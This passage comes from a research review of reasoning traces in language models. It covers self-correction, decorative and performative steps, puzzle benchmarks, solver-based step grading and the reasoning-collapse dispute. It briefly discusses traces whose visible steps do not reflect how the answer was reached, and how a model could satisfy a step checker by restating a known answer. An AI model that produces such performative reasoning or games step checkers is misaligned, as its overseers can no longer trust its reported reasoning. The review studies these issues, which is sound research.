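These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were correct and left nothing to fix. It is better to compare the number of corrections with the number of wrong first answers. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so continuing removed about a fifth of its errors. On MATH-500, stopping raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%, so continuing more than halved it. Some of the loss may have occurred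 because the stopping program interrupted the model before it had really answered, but a user who cares about accuracy would probably want the extra text.

Training seems to improve first answers much more than reflection. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction made no clear difference. Training on the text after an answer can therefore help even when such text rarely changes the answer in use.

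### Revision in failing traces

Hesitation in a trace often accompanies a wrong answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Using GPT-4o to detect shifts in strategy, they found that the model abandoned one strategy for another in 6.31% of traces. The smallest model answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one.

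That comparison is misleading because the model almost never solved Rush Hour and shifted far more often there than elsewhere. By the paper's counts, over four fifths of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the difference to about 8 points, still a substantial gap. On crosswords, shifted traces were correct more often, but after the same adjustment, the difference could be due to chance.

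d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts symptoms of unstable inference. They may be right, but an attempt that has gone wrong also gives the model more reason to change course. A shift could then come before a wrong answer without causing it, or even improve the odds in an attempt that would otherwise almost certainly fail.

Prompting a model to reconsider did help, mainly on math. The researchers asked each question again, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 attempts changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour. Comparing only the first and second attempts does not show whether the wording mattered or whether any prompt to keep working would have helped.

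The pattern of revisions may be more informative than their number. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) analysed 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They used the same model, with thinking switched off, to score each line for how strongly it backtracked. They counted backtracks no more than 500 words apart as one burst.

On the 2024 problems, the first moderate-to-severe backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones, so early backtracking was not a sign of failure. But wrong traces kept backtracking, averaging 4.0 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with 1.2 in correct traces. In the last 5% of a trace, about 10% of lines backtracked in wrong traces and under 2% in correct ones. Wrong traces also averaged more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

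Much of the difference in burst counts comes from length. The typical wrong trace had 14,898 words and the typical correct one 5,752, so the rates were roughly 0.27 and 0.21 bursts per thousand words. Late backtracking is the stronger evidence because it is measured at the same relative position in each trace.

A failing trace is also easier to recognise once it has finished. After 2,000 words, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi discarded the traces that their burst-based rule flagged as likely to fail. This removed 21.7% of the traces for the 2024 problems, but accuracy among the rest was 73.5%, barely above the 73.2% for all traces. After 5,000 words, the rule discarded 64.6%, and accuracy among the rest fell to 68.2%. Discarding every trace longer than the word limit did far worse than using the rule.

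Models also fail to revise when they should. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, began a trace with a nearly complete correct solution, added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter version of R1 then answered correctly 94.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the result in the solution by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Both models sometimes recovered from the error but more often did not. Qwen3-8B's low score even with a correct start suggests that an unnecessary "Alternatively" can lead a model away from a good solution.

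### Decorative "aha" steps

A check can be correct and still have no influence on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested for this by changing the numbers in a trace. For each step $s$, they made an altered version $s'$ and forced an answer after each. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. If $p$ is the model's confidence in its original final answer in the intact case and $q$ in the altered case, the step's "true-thinking score" is

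$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\,|p(s) - p(s')| + |q(s) - q(s')|\,\big)$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are damaged. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16. Including the damaged case helps when a trace repeats itself, because a step can matter as a backup even when the rest of the trace makes it unnecessary.

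Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the numbers before a correct self-check were altered, and the model gave the wrong answer those numbers led to instead of the right answer in the check.

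The researchers could sometimes make the model use such checks. They took the difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at a check the model had ignored. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of cases. The text already contained the information, but whether the model used it depended on the model's internal state.

The share of decorative steps is less certain than the precise threshold makes it seem. Forced answering underestimates the importance of plans, as it did in Bogdan and colleagues' comparison, and changing numbers is a poor way to test whether a sentence like "let me try another approach" matters. In the damaged case, the check contradicts everything before it, so a model that follows the earlier steps may have processed the check and rejected it.

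The model largely kept its accuracy when it answered from a trace with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that a lot of trace text isn't useful: "You can actually take it out." But the model may have needed the deleted steps to produce the ones that remain, so removing steps from a finished trace is different from never writing them.

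Training on shortened traces is a better test. After training on 300 of them, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH problems. The average length of its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, though the paper describes the reasoning as 66% shorter.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example of valid steps that came after the answer had settled. A 14-billion-parameter version of R1 was asked which of five students had the greatest average speed. Its internal probability for the final answer was 0.97 at the first step. It then wrote ten more steps, all with correct arithmetic, and concluded that the student was Evelyn. The probability never moved by more than 0.03. The paper cautions that its method may detect a leaning towards the word "Evelyn" rather than knowledge of the solution.

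### Why the findings differ

Boppana and colleagues treat revision markers as signs of real uncertainty, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro find that revisions correlate with wrong answers. Both can be true, because models hesitate more and make more mistakes when they are unsure. Kang and colleagues' results come mostly from cases where the model has already found the right answer to a manageable problem and is rechecking it. These findings don't rule out decisive revisions on hard problems. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled traces on problems of middling difficulty, sentences that backtracked were among the most influential.

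The results also depend on whether a study scores individual steps or whole traces. Suppose 40 steps in a trace have no effect on the answer and one corrects it. A study that scores steps would report that 98% of them had no effect, while a study that scores whole traces would count this one as a successful revision.

Definitions differ even more. In the island puzzle, Kang and colleagues would count the change from two knaves to a knave and a knight as a correction, but would put the real check and the idle "wait" in the same category, since both repeat the answer. They would miss "suppose A is a knight; wait, that's impossible", because the model had not yet given an answer. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro might not count any of these, because they look for a change of strategy. *ReasonOps* (2026) has a judge separate local repairs, such as correcting one multiplication, from changes to the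 overall plan. A search for revision markers would miss unannounced changes of plan, such as Qwen's on Countdown late in training.

### Training idle steps away

If some steps come after the answer is settled, developers could train models not to write them. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried this with ProFIL, a modified form of GRPO. They first used forced answering to find the earliest point at which a trace yielded the correct answer, and labelled every later step as "theater". They then trained a probe to recognise such steps from the activations of a fixed copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, an attempt with reward $r$ and an average probe score of $\bar{p}$ received

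$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{p} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct attempt earned no credit if its theater exceeded the threshold $\tau$, which was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for the other tasks. The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO. The theater rate is the share of traces that the probe flagged or, for tool use, the average share of flagged blocks in a trace.

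| Task | Theater rate, GRPO | Theater rate, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The theater rate clearly fell only in programming. In the other three tasks, the confidence intervals overlap, and the "100%" fall in mathematics was from about three flagged traces in 500 to none. The programming accuracy reported here comes from the finished models. The paper's headline comparison uses the best scores during training, where ProFIL leads by 37% to 30%. With 131 test problems and one training run per method, neither accuracy difference is strong evidence.

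Boppana and colleagues found reasoning on MMLU-Redux highly performative, yet ProFIL's probe flagged almost none of the traces from that benchmark. The rates measure different things, because ProFIL's evaluation flags a trace only when its overall score reaches 0.9, while Boppana and colleagues measured how far the text lagged behind the answer. Parekh and Goyal also used a 7-billion-parameter model, which probably needs more of its trace to answer these questions than the full R1 does.

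Penalizing longer traces did not have the same effect. On programming, it produced the shortest traces but raised the theater rate to 37.4%, so the model seems to have cut useful reasoning along with the padding, or instead of it.

Since the probe helped train the model, the model might have learned to pad in ways the probe missed. Parekh and Goyal therefore had GPT-4.1 assess 100 programming traces from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the GRPO traces and 73% of the ProFIL traces as faithful. New forced-answering labels also agreed with the probe throughout training, which is some evidence against hidden padding.

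Parekh and Goyal say that the method preserves self-correction, because mistakes and repairs before the first correct answer don't count as theater. In one trace, the model answered 1,200, then corrected this to 200 after subtracting a dragon's reach, which it had left out. Only the text after that correction counted as theater. But a model can reach the right answer, change to a wrong one and then return to the right one. In the pen example, the forced answer was correct after sentence 3, wrong after sentence 4 and correct again after sentence 5. ProFIL would label sentence 5 as theater, even though it corrects the mistake.

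## How answers and steps are graded on logic puzzles

A program can check whether a step in a logic puzzle trace is right, whereas on other tasks researchers usually have to ask a person or another language model. A program can also write the puzzle, set its difficulty and guarantee that it has exactly one solution.

Most of this research uses either knights-and-knaves puzzles, like the island puzzle, or zebra puzzles. In a zebra puzzle, people live in a row of numbered houses, and each has a different drink, hobby and so on. The player fills in the whole grid of houses and attributes from clues such as "the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker".

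*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates zebra puzzles. The program fills a grid at random and lists the clues that are true of it, then removes clues one at a time as long as the remaining clues still allow only one grid. It checks this with a solver, a program that finds the arrangements satisfying a set of logical statements or proves that there are none. Puzzles written by hand are more likely to have more than one solution. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, found that two of their own puzzles had two solutions each, so a grader with one stored answer could have marked a correct reply wrong.

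These puzzles require no outside knowledge, and a newly generated one is very unlikely to be in a model's training data. When the answer is a list of moves, as in Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, a program can check each move in the answer.

### The chance of guessing right

A knights-and-knaves puzzle with $n$ islanders has $2^n$ possible answers, because each islander is either a knight or a knave. A grid puzzle with $n$ houses and $m$ attributes, such as name and drink, has $(n!)^m$ possible grids, because the values of each attribute can be ordered in $n!$ ways.

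| Puzzle | Possible answers, and so the odds against a blind guess |
|---|---|
| 2 islanders | 4 |
| 8 islanders | 256 |
| 3 houses, 3 attributes | 216 |
| 4 houses, 5 attributes | About 8 million |
| 6 houses, 6 attributes | About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8 houses, 10 attributes | About 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ |

These odds rule out only blind guessing. A model that has worked out everything except which of two people drinks tea has an even chance of getting the whole grid right by guessing.

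Some graders also report the share of cells a model gets right, which is much easier to raise by luck. In a puzzle with $n$ houses, putting each attribute's values in random order gets one cell in $n$ right on average. ZebraLogic puzzles have at most six houses, so random ordering would average at least 16.7%. Llama-3.1-8B got 13.7%, which suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable to the grading program.

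A similar fault may explain an odd result from Usmanova and colleagues. Claude Haiku solved two of their 14 puzzles when it answered directly but none, not even the four easy ones, when told to think step by step. Usmanova and colleagues say the comparison figures for another Claude model need to be redone with a corrected program for reading answers.

### ZebraLogic and later models

Lin and colleagues published 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. The table gives the share of puzzles that models solved in early 2025, grouped by the number of possible grids. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every cell right.

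| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best of three runs) | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

ZebraLogic calls the drop in accuracy on more complex puzzles a "curse of complexity" and argues that larger models will not overcome it. Writing longer reasoning helped much more than increasing model size. The number of possible grids is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the paper also measures how often the solver Z3 hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 such conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the number of tokens levelled off.

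The highest score on the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, according to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). The top model was o3-mini at high effort, which dates from early 2025, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of what current models can do. Skaisgiris and colleagues reached 97.9% by having a language model translate the clues for a solver, which then solved the puzzles. That score mostly measures how well the model translates, since the solver makes the deductions. They also released 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes.

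Newer models have made rapid progress on other hard puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not solve any of 200 very hard sudokus, 200 grid puzzles called Snowflake, or 200 mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute, but still failed on some of the sudokus. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 300 pencil puzzles and found that models released before late 2024 solved none or almost none of them. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20%.

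Running out of tokens accounts for some of these failures. On 50 of the hard sudokus, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens 14 times, while only three of its completed grids broke a sudoku rule. In tests by Skaisgiris and colleagues, the ordinary version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 66.1% of ZebraLogic puzzles, and the thinking version solved 27.5%. Those tests had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which probably cut off many of the longer traces.

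### Changing one statement

A model can also give the right answer because it remembers the puzzle. To test for this, researchers change a puzzle slightly so that its solution changes. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) includes a puzzle in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Changing "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's statement swaps their roles, so a model that repeats the old answer gets both wrong.

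Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that replaces one statement, or part of one, and confirms that the solution has changed. They measure memorisation as

$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{consistently correct}}{\text{total}}$$

where the consistently correct puzzles are those that the model solves both before and after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change, its score is (90 − 40)/100, or 0.5. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is good news only if accuracy is high.

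A model can also score well above zero without remembering any puzzles. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle of a certain size, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before. It would solve about 60 of 100 original puzzles, and about 36 of those 60 again after they were changed. The other 24 would give it a score of 0.24. Its score therefore needs to be compared with its score on unseen puzzles, and Xie and colleagues made that comparison.

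The researchers trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, and scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. But the models also learned something that carried over to new puzzles. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones. It had previously solved almost none, and blind guessing would solve 0.4%. Training on worked solutions helped even when one step in each came from a different puzzle.

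When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while Llama3-8B scored around 0.8 on the training puzzles. The drop seems to come more from a habit of treating knights as honest than from memory of particular puzzles, so the score depends on how the puzzles are changed as well as on what the model remembers.

Changing a statement in a puzzle does not show whether a model has practised on similar puzzles. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a model that has seen the test question from one that has seen thousands like it, and consider both a problem for tests of reasoning. Practice on similar puzzles is harder to object to, because a person who solved new puzzles after practising on thousands would normally get credit for reasoning.

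Famous puzzles are the most likely to be in the training data. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the remembered solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles and on lookalikes with the trick removed. All nine did worse on the lookalikes, with the smallest drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models were more likely to solve riddles they had memorised better, but less likely to solve the lookalikes of those riddles.

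### Checking each deduction with a solver

To grade the steps, a program first has to translate each one into a formal statement, such as "the drink in house 3 is milk". The solver then tests whether the statement follows from the puzzle. If $\Gamma$ stands for the rules and clues and $z$ for the step, it looks for a grid that satisfies $\Gamma$ but makes $z$ false. If there is none, the step follows. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use four such tests:

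| Verdict | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| Valid | No grid satisfies the rules and clues and makes the step false |
| Tautological | The step is true in every grid the rules allow, even without the clues |
| Novel | The step is valid, the rules and the earlier steps do not already imply it, and it is not equivalent to any clue |
| Contradictory | No grid satisfies the rules, the clues, the earlier accepted steps and this step together |

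The puzzle as a whole already implies every valid step, so the solver tests whether a step is novel by leaving out the clues and checking whether the rules and earlier steps alone imply it. A step that only restates a clue isn't novel, but one that draws a new conclusion from a single clue can be.

A small puzzle from Lin and colleagues shows how this works. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. One drinks milk, one tea and one water. Their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues are:

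1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Suppose a model writes this trace:

| Step | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three people live in different houses. | Tautological |
| 2 | The cook is to the left of the milk drinker, so milk isn't in house 1. | Valid and novel |
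| 3 | Milk isn't in house 2 either, so it is in house 3. | Valid and novel |
| 4 | So house 3 doesn't have tea. | Valid but adds nothing |
| 5 | The cook is in house 2. | Valid and novel |
| 6 | Eric drinks milk, so he lives in house 2. | Contradictory |
| 7 | Arnold isn't in house 1, so he lives in house 2. | Valid and novel |
| 8 | That leaves Peter in house 1 and Eric in house 3. | Valid and novel |
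| 9 | Peter has tea and gardening, Arnold has water, and Eric has photography. | Valid and novel |

The final grid is correct, so a grader who looks only at the answer gives full marks. But in step 6 the model puts Eric in house 2, although it had already put his milk in house 3 in step 3. It never retracts Eric's placement, and it later puts Arnold in house 2 as well.

The solver accepts step 7 even though the reasoning in that step has a gap. Clue 1 rules out house 1 for Arnold but not house 3. He can't live in house 3 because its resident drinks milk and he drinks water, but step 7 doesn't mention this. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the puzzle, not from the reason given.

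The weakness is worse when a puzzle has only one solution, because any statement about the grid then follows from the clues if it is true in the solution and contradicts them if it is false. A model that copied the grid from an answer key and stated it one cell at a time would produce only valid steps, most of them novel. The checker of Puduppully and colleagues is stricter on this point because it requires each calculation to use the right earlier quantities.

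Usmanova and colleagues use a more lenient check. Their program keeps a list of the values still possible in each cell and rejects a claim only if it conflicts with claims already accepted. It would accept "Eric lives in house 1" as an opening step, because nothing has ruled that out yet. They acknowledge that the program can accept an invented claim if it is consistent with the earlier ones.

Ali and colleagues also describe the opposite mismatch, in which the steps are sound but the answer is wrong. In their example, a model works out that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, then swaps their jobs in its final answer. A grader who checks only the steps misses the mistake, and one who checks only the answer gives no credit for the derivation. They therefore also test whether the steps and the final answer can all be true together.

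### Training on the solver's verdicts

Ali and colleagues used these verdicts as rewards in a training method called Spring. The model translates the clues into formal statements, writes each step in both plain language and the solver's language, and gives a final grid. Each attempt then earns

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

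$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

On zebra puzzles, $r_{\text{accuracy}}$ is 1 for a fully correct grid and 0 otherwise. If the solver cannot use the translated clues, the attempt earns only $r_{\text{base}}$. Assuming that the other terms also run from 0 to 1, a readable attempt earns at most 0.60 with a wrong answer and at least 0.70 with a right one, however bad its steps. The quality of the steps therefore mainly affects how attempts with the same result rank against each other.

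The table compares Spring with training that rewarded answers and readable output but not the quality of the steps. For both the untrained models and the models trained this way, it shows results from the better of two prompts.

| Model | ZebraLogic: before training | ZebraLogic: answer reward | ZebraLogic: Spring | Knights and knaves: answer reward | Knights and knaves: Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
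| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.0% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 55.7% | 81.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% | 77.1% | 93.1% |

The paper's abstract reports gains on ZebraLogic of up to 49.71 percentage points over the untrained model and up to 15.43 over the best answer-only training. For three of the four models, however, the gain over answer-only training was between 6 and 7 points.

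Rewarding progress seems to matter more than punishing contradictions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 61.4% of the zebra puzzles without the novelty reward, and 66.1% when Ali and colleagues also removed the contradiction penalty. With the full method, solved puzzles took an average of 22 steps, compared with 35 without the novelty reward, and contradictions in failed traces fell from 6.77 to 0.46 per 100 steps.

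Training against a checker predictably produces steps that the checker accepts, so the gain in correct answers is the stronger evidence. Even in failed traces, the solver rated 99% of the readable steps as valid. Those traces averaged only nine steps, so some may have stopped before completing the grid. Others may have started from a mistranslated clue. The model translates the clues for the solver, so the solver can rate a step as valid even if it follows from a mistranslation.

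### Model judges and process reward models

Most traces are ordinary prose about questions that have no formal version, and researchers use other models to grade these traces. A model judge is a general language model instructed to assess the text. A process reward model scores each step and is usually trained on steps that people or programs have labelled.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, compared a process reward model with a checker that keeps a record of what the trace has established. In the checker, a language model translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a fact, making an assumption or abandoning a case. A program then builds a tree with a branch for each assumption and tests every deduction against what holds on its branch. Four experts reviewed a sample of the steps that each method had flagged in traces by Qwen3-8B.

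| Method | Flagged steps that experts confirmed as unsupported | Confirmed unsupported steps that the method found |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| The model's own confidence in its tokens | 11% | 11% |

In one zebra trace, the process reward model missed a step that violated an assumption made 24 steps earlier, then flagged the later step in which Qwen correctly withdrew that assumption. The comparison puts the process reward model at a disadvantage, since it has 7 billion parameters and was built for mathematics but is used here on puzzles and planning. The right-hand column counts only errors that at least one method flagged, so it leaves out errors that all of them missed.

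General reward models have not been much help in choosing between answers either. When Lin and colleagues sampled 32 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o, at least one was right for 60.3% of puzzles. Picking the answer whose cells agreed most with the others solved 38.0%, compared with 33.9% for picking the answer preferred by a leading reward model designed for chat.

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a simpler method, in which a classifier checks whether each sentence contradicts the next. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the resulting coherence score had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. They take this as evidence that coherence is separate from correctness. That may be right, but the lack of correlation could also mean that the score is very noisy. This method would miss the contradiction in the zebra trace above, because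 steps 3 and 6 are not adjacent and conflict only if one knows that Eric drinks milk.

Zhang and colleagues trained their scoring model on pairs of traces that both reached the right answer, so it avoids rewarding a trace merely for its answer. To choose the better trace in each pair, a judge mapped how the steps depended on one another, then compared the traces for soundness and wasted effort, both in overall structure and in individual steps. Judges can favour whichever text they read first, so Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts. This makes the labels more stable, but the judge can still be consistently wrong, and no solver was used to check its verdicts.

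### Errors that never reach the answer

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, followed what happened to errors after a model had written them. They divided 1,260 traces from five models into short steps and used language models to link each step to the earlier steps it built on. For mathematics and science questions, another model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. Among the erroneous steps written by reasoning models:

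- 79.6% had no link to the final answer;
- 14.4% led to a wrong final answer;
- 6.0% had a link to a final answer that was nevertheless right.

These figures are shares of errors, not of traces, so many of the traces could still end in wrong answers. But the figures show that the number of errors in a trace poorly predicts whether its answer is right, especially in long traces that try several approaches.

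The 79.6% depends on the links, which describe how parts of the text relate to each other. On traces that people had annotated, the best language model's links scored 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A missed link can make an influential error look unused. An error can also affect later text without any visible link. Lee and colleagues' links did not closely match the results of a method that measures how much each step changes the model's predictions for later steps.

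Many errors went unused because the models corrected them. Models rechecked a recent step about 19 times per trace, far more often than they rechecked a final answer. When a recheck led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after. Kang and colleagues found that text after a first answer seldom changed anything, but they looked only at that text, and much of the useful correction may happen earlier.

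Li and colleagues also found that the effect of an error depends on whether it is part of the derivation behind the final answer. On all three of their tasks, most wrong answers but few right ones relied on deductions that the established facts did not permit. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these deductions. In a sixth to a third of failed traces, the model found a complete correct solution and then abandoned it, which a grade based on the final answer can't show.

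Whether to deduct marks for errors that a model explores and then discards depends partly on the purpose of the grade. Someone paying for tokens has reason to count every detour. Someone checking whether the answer is justified should look at the steps that support it, and Zhang and colleagues do something similar by judging individual steps only along the main path to the answer. Penalising every change of direction would be a mistake for either purpose. When a search for words like "alternatively" flagged steps as premature switches, Li and colleagues found that half of those steps were leaving a branch that could no longer lead to the solution.

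Graders need to treat false assumptions separately from false assertions. If step 6 of the zebra trace had read "Suppose Eric lives in house 2; then milk is there too, which clue 6 forbids", it would have been a sound argument that he lives elsewhere. A checker that reads only "Eric lives in house 2" would still call it contradictory, so it has to record which statements are assumptions and test later statements on that basis, as ARBOR does. If the trace had asserted that Eric lives in house 2 and later corrected this, the steps behind the answer could still form a valid derivation. The actual trace neither marks the statement as an assumption nor corrects it, so it should lose marks for step 6 even though its answer is right.

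## Puzzles of growing size and the dispute over collapse

Some puzzles can grow without any change to their rules, so researchers can use them to find the size at which a model starts to fail. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models on such puzzles collapsed to near zero beyond a certain size. They preferred puzzles to competition mathematics because models may have seen the competition problems in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, for example, although human contestants did better.

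### Four puzzles and a program that checks every move

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1, so 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8 |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1, so 24 for 4 of each colour |
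| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs with a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly in proportion to the number of blocks |

To move *n* disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

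For each puzzle, a simulator applied the model's moves one by one, checked whether each was legal, and recorded the first illegal one. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. It did not have to be the shortest solution. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size.

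On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking helped. On the largest, both kinds of model scored zero.

To show the format, the prompts gave full solutions to the three-disk Hanoi puzzle and the two-pair River Crossing puzzle, both in the easy range. In a published trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed the two-pair crossing. It judged safe positions unsafe, missed a real violation in its third move, and declared the result correct.

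The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping, and three pairs in River Crossing. They could make a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but fail a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing examples in training.

The traces became longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, mostly while the models were well below their token limits. The drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far the models' reasoning effort can scale. But they counted only the tokens in the trace, not those in the final answer. If a model stops drafting long move lists in its trace and goes straight to the answer, its trace gets shorter even though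 it may write just as much in total.

### Solutions inside the trace

The prompts asked the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution, so the researchers could find candidate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces by searching for "moves =" and similar patterns. They removed comments, put the moves into a standard format, and ran each candidate through the simulator. They then plotted whether each candidate was correct against its position in the trace, as a fraction of the trace's length.

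With one to four disks, the early candidate solutions were usually right and accuracy fell later in the trace. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly as the trace went on. With eight or more disks, it was close to zero throughout. Shojaee and colleagues call the pattern on small puzzles overthinking, because the model finds the answer and then explores wrong alternatives.

The way they counted candidates exaggerates this fall. When a trace contained the same list of moves more than once, they kept only the first copy. A trace that found the right answer, confirmed it four times and then tried one wrong alternative would count as one right solution followed by one wrong one. Their published two-disk trace shows this kind of repetition, with Claude writing out the same correct solution again and again. The repeats waste tokens, but they are as correct as the first solution.

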